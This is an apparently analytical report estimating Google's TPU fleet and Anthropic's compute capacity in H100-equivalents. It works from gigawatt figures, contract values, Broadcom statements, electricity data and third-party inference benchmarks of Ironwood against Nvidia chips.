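| IT power | 598,000 | 1.4 million |
| Facility power at peak, PUE of 1.2 | 498,000 | 1.2 million |
| Facility power at peak, PUE of 1.7 | 352,000 | 0.8 million |
| Average facility power over a year | 1.08 million | 2.5 million |

For an efficient operator such as Google, confusing IT power with facility power changes the estimate by about a sixth, far less than confusing peak power with average power, which changes it by a factor of two.

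Epoch assumes that AI companies usually mean IT power when they give figures in gigawatts. It assigns a 90% probability to this reading of OpenAI's own figure, partly because OpenAI would have surprisingly few chips if the figure were facility power. If the 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic were facility power, the estimate would fall to about 1 million H100e at a PUE of 1.2, or 865,000 at a PUE of 1.4. Both are within Epoch's interval, which it made wide enough to cover most of this risk.

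Mistaking contracted capacity for running capacity can cause a much larger error than confusion over cooling. Anthropic's April 2026 agreement with Amazon secures "up to 5 gigawatts", but Anthropic expected only about one gigawatt of it by the end of the year. Using the full figure for 2026 would overstate capacity about fivefold.

### A million TPUs and "well over a gigawatt"

In October 2025 Anthropic and Google announced a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* gives the deal's size as "up to one million TPUs", and Google Cloud's press release (2025) says it will bring "well over a gigawatt of capacity" online in 2026. The two figures seem to disagree when converted, since a million Ironwoods are 2.33 million H100e, while one gigawatt at the TPU fleet's average efficiency is only 1.01 million H100e.

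| Assumption | IT power | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gigawatt at the 2025 fleet average | 1.0 GW | mixed | 1.01 million |
| One gigawatt of Ironwood | 1.0 GW | 598,000 | 1.39 million |
| 1.2 gigawatts of Ironwood | 1.2 GW | 718,000 | 1.67 million |
| A million Ironwoods | 1.67 GW | 1 million | 2.33 million |

Part of the gap comes from using the fleet's average efficiency, which older v5 chips pull down. A deal for 2026 would supply mostly new chips. Using Ironwood's efficiency of 1,394 instead of the fleet average of 1,009 adds 0.38 million H100e, or 29% of the gap.

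The other 0.94 million H100e comes from the imprecise phrases "up to" a million chips and "well over a gigawatt". A million Ironwoods need 1.67 gigawatts of IT power, which is consistent with both phrases. If Anthropic receives all of them, the whole 0.94 million comes from counting "well over a gigawatt" as exactly one. If the true figure is 1.2 gigawatts, that rounding accounts for 0.28 million, and the other 0.66 million is chips that are included in "up to" a million but that Anthropic may never receive. The announcements don't give enough detail to tell how the 0.94 million splits. They also set a date only for the gigawatt, so some of the million chips could arrive after 2026.

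Neither announcement says that every chip will be an Ironwood. A million v6e chips would need only 0.66 gigawatts, so at least a third of a million chips would have to be Ironwoods for the total to exceed one gigawatt. The mix hardly affects a conversion from power to H100-equivalents, because v6e and Ironwood provide almost the same compute per megawatt, so the gigawatt figure is a better starting point here than the chip count.

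Broadcom's later statements suggest that the 2026 deliveries will be well short of a million chips. In Broadcom's *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Hock Tan speaks of "the 1 gigawatt of Ironwood we are deploying in 2026" for Anthropic. That would be about 600,000 chips, if he meant IT power. He may have counted only the chips Broadcom supplies to Anthropic directly, not those Anthropic rents from Google. A sensible estimate is that the deal adds 1.0 to 1.2 gigawatts, or 1.4 to 1.7 million H100e, in 2026.

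### From contract value to gigawatts

One can also estimate a contract's power capacity from its value, but only if one knows which costs the contract covers. A one-gigawatt site with Nvidia chips costs roughly $10 to 15 billion for buildings, cooling and power supply, and another $30 to 35 billion for servers, networking and installation. The buildings last 10 to 15 years and the hardware about five. Spreading the costs over those lifetimes and adding $2 to 2.5 billion a year for electricity and maintenance gives a total of about $9 to 11 billion a year.

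Whoever pays for the hardware needs about five years of income to recover the cost. A cloud company would therefore want a five-year contract worth $55 to 65 billion, including its profit. News reports could describe the same one-gigawatt project as worth $10 billion (the buildings, or one year of use), $30 billion (the hardware), $45 billion (buildings and hardware) or $60 billion (the whole contract).

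On this reasoning, a deal for "tens of billions of dollars" and over a gigawatt could be a five-year contract at about $12 billion a year for 1.2 gigawatts of facility power. At a PUE of 1.2, that provides one gigawatt of IT power, or 1.4 million H100e, which is close to the estimate from Broadcom's statement. TPU capacity could cost up to 25% less than Nvidia capacity, since Nvidia's profit makes up about a quarter of the contract price. At the full 25% discount, the same money would buy a third more power.

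The rule of $12 billion per gigawatt per year fits one of two other contracts but not the other. Forkast reports that Anthropic will pay $10 billion over six years for 133 megawatts of Nvidia capacity in Norway, which is $12.5 billion per gigawatt per year. But Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026. If they are GB200s, as Epoch's description suggests, they need about 230 megawatts of IT power, and the price is $48 billion per gigawatt per year. The rule would give 0.9 gigawatts for that contract, four times the 230-megawatt estimate. Google probably paid extra to get capacity quickly.

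#### Anthropic's stock-market filing

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing give much larger sums. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft about $45 billion, even if it leaves the capacity unused. At $12 billion per gigawatt per year, the Google commitment would pay for 2.0 gigawatts of facility power for five years, or 2.7 gigawatts with the 25% discount for TPUs. If all of that power went to Ironwoods, they would equal 2.3 to 3.1 million H100e.

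That estimate assumes five-year contracts, and longer contracts would mean fewer gigawatts. It also leaves out chips that Anthropic leases through investment vehicles rather than from Google. Forkast says these vehicles have taken on $71 billion of debt.

The total depends on what one counts. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) used the October filing. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by November an amended filing listed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations. At $60 billion per gigawatt, $276 billion, $567 billion and $901 billion would be 4.6, 9.5 and 15 gigawatts. The last conversion is close to meaningless because the rule assumes five years and some obligations run to 2045.

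The payments due in a single year are easier to interpret. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, enough to rent 5.9 gigawatts at $12 billion per gigawatt. The true figure is probably lower, since not all of the money is for renting computing power. In its investor document, OpenAI projected that Anthropic would reach 7 to 8 gigawatts before the end of 2027, counting all types of chip.

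### Commitments for 2027 and 2028

In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPUs starting in 2027. Broadcom's regulatory filing gave the capacity as 3.5 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027*. In June, Broadcom CEO Hock Tan described an April agreement for "another five gigawatts", according to the call transcript published by MarketBeat.

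The 3.5 and 5 gigawatts therefore almost certainly refer to the same agreement, and adding them to get 8.5 would count it twice. The figures may differ because the order grew or because Broadcom counted it differently. The 5 gigawatts are in addition to the one gigawatt for 2026 and separate from the 5 gigawatts in the Amazon agreement, which are for Trainium chips.

Broadcom and two investment firms plan to finance "more than 20 gigawatts" of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. This presumably covers the same hardware as Tan's delivery plans for the two companies, which add up to about 22 gigawatts, so adding the two figures would probably count it twice.

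In September Tan said Broadcom could deliver "an incremental 10 gigawatts" to Anthropic in 2028. The table converts his outlook into H100-equivalents using both the 2025 fleet's efficiency and Ironwood's, assuming the gigawatts refer to IT power.

| Year | New TPU capacity for Anthropic | At 1,009 H100e per MW | At 1,394 H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 GW of Ironwood | 1.0 million | 1.4 million |
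| 2027 | 5 GW of TPU 8i | 5.0 million | 7.0 million |
| 2028 | 10 GW, chip not named | 10.1 million | 13.9 million |

#### Which efficiency to use

For capacity that doesn't exist yet, Ironwood's value of about 1,400 H100e per megawatt is a better default than the fleet average, although most of the chips delivered in 2027 will be 8i. If the 8i scores 2.55 H100e and uses as much power as Ironwood, it provides about 1,530 H100e per megawatt. If its TDP is 1,200 watts, it provides 1,220. The 5 gigawatts would then be 6.1 to 7.6 million H100e, compared with about 7 million at Ironwood's efficiency. If the 8i's disputed rating is for 8-bit arithmetic, all of the 8i figures double.

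For 2028, 1,400 is more likely to be too low than too high, because newer chips usually do more work per watt, although Ironwood did not improve on v6e. Tan also told analysts that each new chip uses more power as its performance rises, so fewer fit in a gigawatt. Multiplying the number of Ironwoods in a gigawatt by a newer chip's score would therefore overstate the compute.

#### How much of it will arrive

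Broadcom's revenue forecast appears too low to cover all the gigawatts its customers plan. On the September call, an analyst added up the plans for all of Broadcom's customers and got roughly 10 gigawatts for 2027 and 20 for 2028. Broadcom expected AI revenue of $115 billion and $230 billion in those fiscal years, which is $11 to 12 billion per gigawatt. Tan replied that not all 30 gigawatts would necessarily be in place by then, because customers also need finished buildings and electricity. Later in the call, he said a gigawatt brings Broadcom $20 to 30 billion.

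At that price, $345 billion would pay for 12 to 17 of the 30 gigawatts. The $115 billion for 2027 would pay for 4 to 6 gigawatts across all customers, and Anthropic's 5 gigawatts would cost at least $100 billion. If every customer's plan shrank in proportion, Anthropic would receive 1.9 to 2.9 gigawatts in 2027, or 2.7 to 4.0 million H100e, instead of 7 million. Mizuho's forecast that Broadcom would earn $42 billion from Anthropic in 2027, cited by Tom's Hardware, implies 1.4 to 2.1 gigawatts. About 2 to 3 gigawatts is therefore a more cautious assumption for 2027 than 5.

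Tan's price also conflicts with the chip counts based on Broadcom's revenue. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates 800,000 TPUs for the third quarter of 2026, which would need about 1.3 gigawatts of IT power. But at Tan's price of $20 to 30 billion per gigawatt, Broadcom's $16.7 billion of AI revenue that quarter would cover only 0.6 to 0.8 gigawatts for all its customers. If that price applies to chips already delivered, the TPU count is too high by at least 60%.

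The analyst's $11 to 12 billion fits the chip count much better, since it implies about 1.45 gigawatts for the quarter. Tan didn't dispute the analyst's figure when he first heard it, and agreed that his chips cost less than half as much as the competition's. Tan's $20 to 30 billion may describe full racks with networking, like those Broadcom sells to Anthropic, or newer chips with more memory. The conflict suggests that the 2026 chip counts may be too high.

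### Gigawatt figures for Google itself

On the September call, Tan gave only a dollar figure for Google, "multi-tens of billions of dollars of TPUs annually", so the analyst's total of 30 gigawatts must include a guess for Google. That total leaves about 9 gigawatts over two years for customers other than Anthropic and OpenAI. Subtracting the 3 gigawatts that Meta plans to deploy through 2028 leaves roughly 6 for Google and two smaller customers. At 1,400 H100e per megawatt, that would be at most 8.4 million H100e, based on one analyst's arithmetic.

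Google's orders can also change quickly. *Google soll 2027 ein Fünftel weniger Broadcom-Chips bestellen* (Seyfferth, 2026) relays a report that Google will order about a million fewer 8i chips from Broadcom in 2027, a cut of a fifth. That would reduce the order from about 5 million chips to 4 million and remove 2.6 million H100e at the 8i's lower score.

Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) highlights "12 GW", which is the clean energy that Google contracted to buy in 2025, including agreements for energy storage. Treating this figure as the TPU fleet's power and multiplying it by the fleet's efficiency would wrongly give 12 million H100e, more than three times Epoch's estimate of all Google's TPUs. Wind and solar farms also produce much less than their rated power on average, and most of the contracted projects will serve future demand.

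### Google's electricity use as a check

Google's electricity figures are better evidence because they come mostly from meters and bills. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* covers the environmental data of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and lists 42,415,800 megawatt-hours for its data centres in 2025. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average of 4.84 gigawatts.

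Epoch's estimate of the TPU fleet implies 3.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 4.4 gigawatts with cooling. This is peak power for every TPU that Google had received, so it isn't directly comparable with the 4.84 gigawatts, which are an average over the whole year. Subtracting one from the other would leave only 0.4 gigawatts for Search, YouTube, storage, Nvidia chips and everything else. At the average power that Google measured for its chips, the full fleet would draw about 2.0 gigawatts, including cooling. Epoch estimates that only about 69% of Google's chips were running at the end of 2025, which lowers the figure to 1.4 gigawatts.

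The yearly average also understates the power at the end of the year, because consumption was rising. New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* reports that data centres used 11.8 TWh, or almost 39%, more than in 2024. If growth was steady, their power draw rose from about 4.1 gigawatts in January to 5.7 in December. TPUs would then account for about a quarter of the December figure, which is plausible.

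#### Testing the growth in 2025

The increase over the year is a stricter test, because Google's older services probably grew more slowly than AI. The table compares this increase with the power new AI chips would need, including cooling. It assumes that Nvidia chips, like TPUs, use about half their rated power on average.

| Change during 2025 | Average facility power |
|---|---|
| New TPUs, if all were running | 1.1 GW |
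| New Nvidia chips, if all were running | 0.5 GW |
| Both, reduced for chips not yet running | 1.1 GW |
| Increase in all of Google's data-centre power | 1.6 GW |

New AI chips would account for about two thirds of the increase, leaving 0.5 gigawatts for everything else. If every chip had been running by December, AI would have accounted for almost the whole increase. The electricity data therefore fit Epoch's estimate best if many of the chips had not yet been installed.

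The test can rule out a much larger fleet. Even if no other service had used more power in 2025, the increase in electricity use could have supported only about 70% more new TPUs than Epoch estimates. The fleet would then have been roughly 5.7 million H100e at the end of the year, compared with Epoch's upper limit of 4.55 million. A smaller fleet is still possible, because ordinary servers could have used the rest of the electricity.

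It also gives some support to the low average power measured for TPUs. If the new TPUs and Nvidia chips in operation had run at full rated power around the clock, they would have needed about 2.2 gigawatts, more than the entire increase.

The data-centre electricity total includes Google's computers in space it rents in other companies' data centres, but not the cooling and other overhead there. Alphabet reports 555,000 tonnes of emissions from that overhead. At the average carbon intensity of Alphabet's electricity, this is about 1.6 million megawatt-hours, or less than 4% of the data-centre total.

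From 2026, Alphabet's electricity figures will leave out more of the world's TPUs, because they cover only equipment under Alphabet's own operational control and not the TPUs that Anthropic and other customers run in their own data centres. The one gigawatt of Ironwood that Broadcom is deploying for Anthropic could add 1.4 million H100e to the world's TPUs without adding to Google's electricity use.

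## Measured performance of TPUs against Nvidia chips

The estimates so far count one H100-equivalent of TPU as equal to one H100. This is a reasonable approximation for training, but for inference its accuracy depends on the chip. In September 2026 tests against Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200, an Ironwood did between 26% less and 3% more work than the two chips' peak ratings predict. The v6e chips that provided most of Google's computing power in 2025 probably fall further short, because their memory is slow for their rating.

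### What the peak rate leaves out

#### Memory

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip must read the model's weights from memory. Reading them takes as long for one user as for many, so operators process many users' requests together, and the chip uses each weight it reads for all of them.

Suppose an H100 runs a model with 70 billion weights, stored in 8-bit as 70 gigabytes. Its memory delivers 3.35 terabytes per second, so one pass through the weights takes 21 milliseconds and a single user gets at most 48 tokens per second. Each token needs about 140 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for every weight. At 48 tokens per second, the chip performs 6.7 TFLOP/s, or 0.3% of its peak. It needs about 295 simultaneous users before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading:

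users needed = peak operations per second ÷ (2 × memory bytes per second)

The table gives this number for several chips and compares their specifications with the H100's. The Nvidia memory figures come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and the TPU figures from Google's specifications.

| Chip | 8-bit peak (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (H100 = 1) | Memory capacity (H100 = 1) | Users needed |
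|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 295 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 | 1.43 | 1.76 | 206 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.27 | 2.39 | 2.25 | 281 |
| TPU v5e | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 240 |
| TPU v5p | 0.46 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 166 |
| TPU v6e | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 560 |
| TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 2.33 | 2.20 | 2.40 | 313 |

The H100e count understates the H200, which counts as exactly one H100e despite having 43% more bandwidth and 76% more memory than the H100. It can overstate the v6e, which needs almost twice as many simultaneous users as the H100 to keep its multipliers busy but has less than half the memory for their data. The chip must store and read a separate record of earlier tokens for each conversation, so it often can't serve enough users at once to approach its peak speed. Ironwood's arithmetic speed, bandwidth and memory are all close to 2.3 times the H100's.

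#### Matrix shapes, links and software

The matrix unit in v6e and Ironwood is a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers, up from 128 by 128 in earlier TPUs. If a matrix is too small for the grid, the compiler fills the gap with zeros, and that part of the grid does no useful work. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B. Its attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, use vectors of 128 numbers, so their matrix multiplications can use at most 50% of the grid. OpenAI's gpt-oss uses vectors of 64, which lowers the limit to 25%. Nvidia's chips work on smaller blocks and lose almost no capacity this way. Google can design its own Gemini models to fit the grid, so this problem mostly affects customers who bring models designed for Nvidia chips.

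Large models run on many chips, which constantly exchange results. An Ironwood's links carry 1.2 terabytes per second in total and an H100's carry 0.9, so Ironwood's lead in link speed is much smaller than its lead in arithmetic. But an H100's fast links usually connect eight chips, while Ironwood's connect up to 9,216. H100e scores are based on peak arithmetic rate, so they capture little of this. For example, the TPU 8i's score doesn't reflect its new network, which cuts the longest path between chips in a group of roughly a thousand from about 16 steps to 7, or its on-chip memory, which is three times as large as its predecessor's.

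Software updates can also make a chip much faster after Google has installed it. Changing how Ironwood fetches attention data sped up token generation by 49% on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. Packing stored conversation data more tightly increased the throughput of a much larger model by 16.5%. A measured score therefore applies to a chip running a particular version of its software, and it can be out of date within months.

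### SemiAnalysis's tests of Ironwood

#### Throughput per chip

The September 2026 tests by SemiAnalysis produced the first third-party inference results for Ironwood. Ibarra and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 397B, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, in FP8 on Ironwood, the B200, and the B300, which is a later Blackwell chip with more memory. Each request had about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and the throughput figures count both.

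The results depend on how quickly each user must receive an answer, because processing more requests together raises total throughput but slows each response. At 20 tokens per second per user, an Ironwood processed 9,364 tokens per second, about 5% more than either Nvidia chip.

For faster service, the published figures are costs, from which throughput can be calculated. SemiAnalysis estimates that an Ironwood costs Google $1.03 an hour. Combining this with the measured throughput and the published cost advantages gives an hourly cost of about $1.21 for an outside buyer of an Ironwood, $1.73 for a B200 and $2.26 for a B300. At 100 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost $0.181 on Ironwood, so at $1.21 an hour the chip produces about 6.7 million tokens an hour, or 1,860 per second.

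| Speed of service | Ironwood, tokens per second | B200 | B300 | Ironwood ÷ B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per second per user (measured) | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 | 1.05 |
| 20-second median response (derived) | 3,430 | 4,530 | 4,760 | 0.76 |
| 100 tokens per second per user (derived) | 1,860 | 2,170 | 2,270 | 0.86 |

The derived rows are calculated on the assumption that the same hourly costs apply throughout. They are consistent with the article's remark that TPUs don't outperform Nvidia's chips across most of the range.

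The B200's 8-bit peak is about 4,500 TFLOP/s, half its 4-bit rating, so an Ironwood should do 2.5% more work than a B200. Dividing the ratios in the table by 1.025 gives 1.03, 0.74 and 0.84, so an H100e of Ironwood did between about 74% and 103% of the work of an H100e of B200. The range should be roughly the same against the H100 itself, because a B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's arithmetic speed, bandwidth and memory. But the H100 would probably fall short of its rating on a model this large, because the weights alone would fill five H100s.

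The tests may be unfair to Ironwood because its software was still in private beta, whereas outside developers have spent years tuning software for Nvidia's chips. But Google chose this model as the first to optimise. Ibarra and colleagues say it makes sense to start with models whose shapes suit the hardware, so an average model might do worse on Ironwood. Ironwood was also slower to start answering, taking a mean of 5.4 seconds to produce the first token with 256 requests in progress, compared with 3.75 for the B200 and 2.4 for the B300.

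The comparison also covers only 8-bit arithmetic. Blackwell chips can switch to 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood doesn't support. SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia kept its lead at 4-bit, with some loss of answer quality. Where that loss is acceptable, an H100e of Ironwood is worth less than these tests suggest.

#### Cost per million tokens

Ironwood does much better on cost, because it is cheaper to own. The first row of this table is derived from the hourly costs above, and SemiAnalysis published the other rows.

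| Speed of service | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per second per user | $0.036 | $0.054 | $0.070 |
| 20-second median response | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |
| 100 tokens per second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |

At the slowest service speed, an outside buyer gets 50% more tokens per dollar from an Ironwood than from a B200, and Google, at its lower internal cost, gets 77% more. The B200 is cheaper per token in a small part of the range, around a 30-second response time. The TPU's cost advantage helps explain why customers want it, but shouldn't raise the number of H100e it counts for, since a lower price doesn't make a chip faster.

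The November tests used longer, more realistic work, in which an AI agent takes many steps and its context keeps growing. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, report results per dollar for four models:

- **GLM-5.2, in FP8.** Ironwood delivered 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the B200, the B300 and AMD's MI355X. Nvidia's chips were still cheaper in 4-bit.
- **Qwen3.5, in FP8.** Ironwood beat the GB300 at every speed of service. It was level with the GB300 running in 4-bit.
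- **Kimi K3, with 4-bit weights.** Ironwood was competitive with the GB300 and delivered 1.15 to 2.5 times as many tokens per dollar as the GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X.
- **Muse Spark Open, with 4-bit weights.** Ironwood was competitive, although Meta had designed the model for GPUs.

At the September hourly costs, an Ironwood with the same throughput as a B200 would deliver 43% more tokens per dollar, and one with the same throughput as a B300 would deliver 87% more. A lead of 1.2 times in tokens per dollar could therefore mean that Ironwood was slower per chip, while a lead of 2.7 times would mean it was faster than either. The Qwen3.5 result shows how much software matters. In September, Google's external software couldn't yet efficiently split reading the prompt and writing the answer between separate groups of chips, and the GB300 had an advantage of about 30% per dollar over part of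 the range. Two months later, with that feature working, Shan and colleagues found Ironwood ahead in 8-bit.

### How much of the peak Google's fleet uses

Benchmarks cover a few models under controlled conditions, whereas Huang and Patterson measured the work that Google's TPUs did in January 2026. They found a fivefold gain in useful operations from v5p to Ironwood, which matches the ratio of the chips' 16-bit peaks (2,307 ÷ 459, or 5.03). Both generations must therefore have reached about the same share of their peak, though Ironwood's share could be up to about 10% higher or lower than v5p's because the fivefold figure is rounded.

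This measurement supports using peak rates to compare the two generations. It also suggests that arithmetic speed limited the work on these chips more than memory bandwidth did. Ironwood has only 2.7 times the memory bandwidth of v5p, so if memory had been the main limit, the gain should have been closer to 2.7-fold than fivefold. The inference isn't certain, since Google may give the two chips different kinds of work. The measurement also doesn't cover Nvidia's chips or how much of its 8-bit peak Ironwood achieves.

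The study's carbon figures give an estimate of the share of peak performance that a v5p achieves. The chip and its part of the host draw about 544 watts on average, or 593 with cooling. At roughly 350 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the average for Alphabet's electricity, that comes to 208 grams an hour. Google reports 712 grams per billion billion operations, so the chip performs about 0.29 billion billion operations an hour. That is 81 TFLOP/s, or 18% of its 16-bit peak. Even a v5p that always drew its full rated power would reach only 27%.

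These averages include idle time. A well-optimised job typically reaches 35 to 50% of peak while it runs, and a poorly optimised one 10 to 20%. H100s also run well below their peak, so low utilisation biases the conversion only if TPUs and H100s reach different shares of peak.

### The Inference Performance Index

*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's alternative measure in November, noting that gains in inference can be much larger than the growth in operations per second suggests. *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. Such an index should leave Ironwood fairly close to its 8-bit score of 2.33 H100e, since Ironwood also has more than twice the H100's memory. It should lower the v6e's score of 0.93 considerably. The exact scores depend on the weight given to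 links between chips. Ironwood's links have only 1.3 times the bandwidth of the H100's but connect far more chips.

Growth rates depend heavily on the choice of measure. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, Li (2026) applies the index to all AI chips sold to date and finds that their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while their 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. If the older chips' scores stayed the same, the new chips added 3.6 times the starting inference capacity but only 1.6 times the starting compute, so they had about 2.25 times as much inference capacity per H100e as the old ones (3.6 ÷ 1.6).

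TPUs went through a similar change. Broadcom shipped about as many TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, but they were mostly Ironwoods instead of v6e. Epoch AI's *AI chips* counts roughly 800,000 chips for that quarter. If all of them were Ironwoods, the total memory bandwidth of quarterly shipments grew 3.8-fold over the year, while their total 8-bit compute grew 2.3-fold.

The total memory bandwidth shipped across the industry has also grown 4.1-fold a year, according to an Epoch chart cited in *the case for more fine grained tracking of compute for ai*. According to the same post, bandwidth is a poor measure for chips such as Groq's, which keep all their data in on-chip memory and have no separate high-bandwidth memory.

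### Is peak performance a vanity metric?

Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, prefers to judge it by "goodput", the useful work a system delivers after losses. 张's *谷歌AI基建主管谈* on Wallstreetcn reports that he called peak operations a "vanity metric". In the interview transcript, the interviewer uses that phrase while summarising their earlier conversation. Vahdat makes the same point more mildly in his answer, calling peak operations a theoretical value for one chip and saying that the speed of real work depends on how thousands of accelerators, host processors and network links perform together.

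Failures are a large part of Vahdat's argument. In a group of 100,000 accelerators, something is always broken, and a single failed part can stop a job that needs all of them to work in step. The operator then has to find the fault, return to the last saved state and repeat the lost calculations. The chips stay busy during the repeated work, but that work adds nothing to goodput. He also says Google has to double its capacity to generate tokens about every six months, and that most of the increase comes from better software and models. A count of H100e would not include that part of the growth.

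Forecasters can't use goodput to convert a fleet because Google doesn't publish it, though Vahdat is right that it is what matters to a company running the chips. Failures also interrupt Nvidia machines, so they would change the ratio between a TPU and an H100 only if one type of chip lost more time than the other. Google still advertises its pods by their peak exaflops.

One reason to use peak operations is that anyone can check the conversion. It needs two numbers from specifications, and it doesn't change when someone rewrites an attention routine. An index requires choosing weights for memory and links, and a benchmark result depends on the model, the serving speed and the skill of the people tuning the software.

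The measure also suits training better than inference. A training run processes huge numbers of tokens together, so it uses each weight many times after reading it, and arithmetic is more often the limit. This argument for the measure will weaken as more of the world's AI chips run inference, which Vahdat expects to reach at least half of all demand for computing power. Direct evidence on training would come from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. Google (2026) published ten results from the November round, covering both Ironwood and Nvidia's Grace Blackwell.

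### The 2025 fleet measured by memory bandwidth

For inference that spends most of its time reading memory, total bandwidth is a better guide than total operations. The calculation has the same form as the one for H100e, with the H100's 3.35 terabytes per second in place of its 1,979 TFLOP/s:

bandwidth equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's memory bandwidth ÷ 3.35 TB/s)

The table applies it to the estimated fleet at the end of 2025, leaving out the v4 chips.

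| Generation | Chips | Bandwidth per chip | H100e by 8-bit peak | H100-equivalents by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | 2,358,000 | 0.82 TB/s | 468,000 | 577,000 |
| v5p | 665,000 | 2.77 TB/s | 308,000 | 550,000 |
| v6e | 2,722,000 | 1.64 TB/s | 2,525,000 | 1,333,000 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | 133,000 | 7.37 TB/s | 309,000 | 293,000 |
| Total | 5,878,000 | | 3,610,000 | 2,753,000 |

The H100e total falls by 24%, from 3.6 million to 2.75 million. The H100e value of the v6e chips falls by almost half, while that of the v5p chips rises by 79%. The v5 generations together supply 41% of the bandwidth but 22% of the 8-bit compute, so retiring them would reduce Google's inference capacity by more than the H100e total implies.

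An Nvidia fleet would not shrink in the same way, because the H200 and B200 have at least as much bandwidth per H100e as the H100. Comparing 8-bit totals therefore overstates Google's capacity for this kind of inference by about a third relative to a company that uses those chips.

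## From chips delivered to compute that DeepMind can use

The fleet totals so far cover every TPU Google had received, including chips not yet installed and chips Google rents to other companies. Google DeepMind, the lab that develops Gemini, can use only part of that fleet. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had about 1.58 million H100e at the end of 2025, a third of the AI computing power Google owned. It estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million, although OpenAI owned almost no chips.

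| Step | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TPUs that Google owned | 3.73 million H100e | 3.07–4.55 million |
| Nvidia chips that Google owned | 1.23 million H100e | 0.95–1.58 million |
| Total owned | 4.98 million H100e | 4.25–5.85 million |
| Share running | 69% | 55–88% |
| Total running | 3.42 million H100e | 2.62–4.55 million |
| DeepMind's share of the running chips | 46% | 32–67% |
| DeepMind's compute | 1.58 million H100e | 1.01–2.55 million |

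The medians don't add up exactly because each comes from a simulation. The TPU figure is the one derived from Broadcom's revenue. For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI starts from analysts' estimates of Google's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, about 8% through 2024 and 9% in 2025. Google had reportedly ordered 400,000 GB200s by August 2024, which would be about a million H100e. However, customers cancelled or delayed some of their GB200 orders when the racks overheated.

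More accurate chip counts would hardly improve the DeepMind estimate. Judging by the widths of the intervals, about 60% of the variance (on a logarithmic scale) comes from DeepMind's share, a quarter from the share of chips running, and only an eighth from the size of the fleet.

### The deployment lag

Broadcom records revenue when it delivers a chip, but someone still has to build the chip into a server and install the server in a data centre. Epoch assumes that this takes between half a quarter and two quarters. The share of chips running is then:

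share running = fleet owned one lag ago ÷ fleet owned now

When a fleet is growing fast, even a short lag between delivery and use can leave much of it idle. Google's fleet grew by about a third in the last quarter of 2025, so about 25% of the computing power it owned in December had arrived since September. A three-month lag would have left that 25% idle, compared with about 5% if the fleet had grown by only 5%. The table assumes growth of a third per quarter and allocates 46% of the running chips to DeepMind.

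| Lag | Share running | Google's running fleet | DeepMind's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 quarters | 87% | 4.3 million H100e | 2.0 million H100e |
| 1 quarter | 75% | 3.7 million | 1.7 million |
| 1.25 quarters | 70% | 3.5 million | 1.6 million |
| 2 quarters | 56% | 2.8 million | 1.3 million |

Epoch's 31% discount therefore corresponds to a lag of about 1.25 quarters, although the middle of its assumed range is one quarter. The difference seems to arise because the model samples the lag for 2024, but for 2025 it directly samples the share of chips that are running, from a range of 55 to 87%. The geometric mean of that range's endpoints is 69%. Sampling the lag for 2025 too would raise the DeepMind estimate to about 1.7 million H100e.

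Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that 16 million of the 20 million H100e of chips sold worldwide are running, assuming a one-quarter lag. This discount is only 20% because the world's stock grew more slowly than Google's.

#### Evidence for the lag

Epoch says it lacks detailed evidence on deployment times. Its best source is CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips and has disclosed an installation time of about three months. By late 2025 CoreWeave said it had deployed over 50,000 chips "within weeks", and Epoch shortened the lag in its CoreWeave model to 0.4 quarters, or about five weeks. But CoreWeave counted from when the data centre was ready, so chips that arrived early could have waited longer.

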